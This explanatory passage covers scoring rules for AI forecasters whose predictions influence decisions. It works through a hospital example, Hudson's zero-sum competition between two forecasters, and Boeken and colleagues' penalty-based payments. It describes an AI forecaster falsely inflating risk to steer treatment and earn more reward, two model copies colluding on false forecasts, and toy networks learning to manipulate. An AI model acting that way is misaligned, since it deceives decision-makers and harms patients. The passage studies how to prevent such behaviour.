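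Asking for a separate forecast for each action gives the AI a new way to influence which action is chosen. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An AI that gives a single forecast and maximises its Brier reward announces exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and will probably die. If the hospital instead asks for a forecast with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower risk, honest answers save most of these patients. But an honest forecast earns an expected reward of 0.84 when the patient gets extra care and 0.91 when the patient doesn't. The AI therefore claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, and the hospital withholds it, so the false forecast is never tested.

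### Two forecasters competing for a fixed total

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the other's, so the two payments always add up to zero. For each treatment, the hospital believes whichever forecast is more favorable. Suppose both forecasters honestly say 90% for no extra care.

| First forecaster's risk with care | Second forecaster's risk with care | Hospital's choice | First forecaster's expected payment | Second forecaster's expected payment |
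|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No care | 0 | 0 |

Making the patient's death more predictable raises both scores by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains from it. If both lie, either can earn 0.56 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster could do better by changing only its own answer, the hospital picks the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true chances. The paper also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this type have this property. With a thousand possible treatments, the hospital could find the best one in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

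The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second one knows nothing and forecasts 50% for everything, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. (Averaging is also safe for two forecasters who share knowledge.) If the first forecaster is honest, the hospital gives care and the forecaster earns 0.09. If it instead forecasts 95% with care, the averages are 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds care and the forecaster earns 0.16. A lone forecaster gained the same 0.07 from this lie. Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but they may also act together.

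Colluding can't raise the forecasters' combined payment, which is always zero, but it can still serve a shared interest in the outcome. If both copies want the hospital to save money, they can both falsely say 95% without losing any payment. Their only incentive not to is the 0.56 that either could earn by breaking the agreement, and a reward cap shrinks that gain along with every other payment.

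A cap does help if a forecaster can act secretly. The rival's forecast works like the earlier forecast in a contest that pays for improvement, so a forecaster gains by far the most from causing events its rival thinks unlikely. A developer who uses this design should be especially sure that the forecasters can do nothing except answer.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks on a problem with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks gain by influencing the choice of action. When networks were trained with an ordinary score, their forecasts became less accurate across the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving, even when random changes to the network made the two forecasts differ. In another test, networks that had already learned to manipulate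 did so less after Hudson stopped rewarding it, roughly as retraining on past questions would. Manipulation fell further and faster when the networks competed against slightly different versions of themselves. The results are encouraging for a toy problem, but nobody had tried to make the networks collude.

### Paying for accuracy without paying for predictability

Boeken and colleagues keep a single forecaster and use the penalty described earlier, which measures only the distance between the forecast and the true chance. With separate forecasts, it applies to each treatment that the hospital actually gives to two or more similar patients. If the hospital gives extra care to ten patients and two die, the penalty for a forecast f is

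(0.2 − f)² − 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 9.

The subtracted term corrects for luck in a small group. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.072, and a forecast of 20% gets −0.018. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty over many such groups is 0.09 for the 50% forecast and zero for the 20% forecast.

The AI now gains nothing by lying about extra care, but it also loses nothing, because the penalty covers only treatments that the hospital actually gives. Even a very slight preference for one treatment could then decide what the AI says, whatever the size of the reward. To penalize such lies, the hospital would have to give every treatment sometimes. One older method chooses treatments at random and divides each score by the probability of the treatment given, so the score for a treatment with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. Capping scores at ten times the ordinary score would remove nine-tenths of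 that weight, and the AI would again have an incentive to steer the choice of treatment. Few hospitals would also agree to withhold care at random.

Boeken and colleagues also describe a payment that works only if the weight on accuracy is small. The hospital pays the AI 1 point for each patient who survives, plus w times its Brier score for the treatment given. Honest forecasts earn 0.8 + 0.84w on average, and the lie about extra care earns 0.1 + 0.91w, so lying earns more only if w is above 10. If the hospital knows only that one treatment's survival rate is at least 70 percentage points higher than the other's, it can safely use any w below 0.7.

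This AI has a stake in the patient's survival, and the limit on w keeps its interest in an accurate forecast from outweighing that stake. If it can act other than by forecasting, it will try to keep the patient alive, or at least to have the patient recorded as alive. Hudson objects to rewards of this kind because they require the decision-maker to put a number on everything that matters. Survival is easy to count, but a regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank would have to specify in advance how much it was worth spending to prevent the failure, and the AI would then exploit whatever the regulator had left out.
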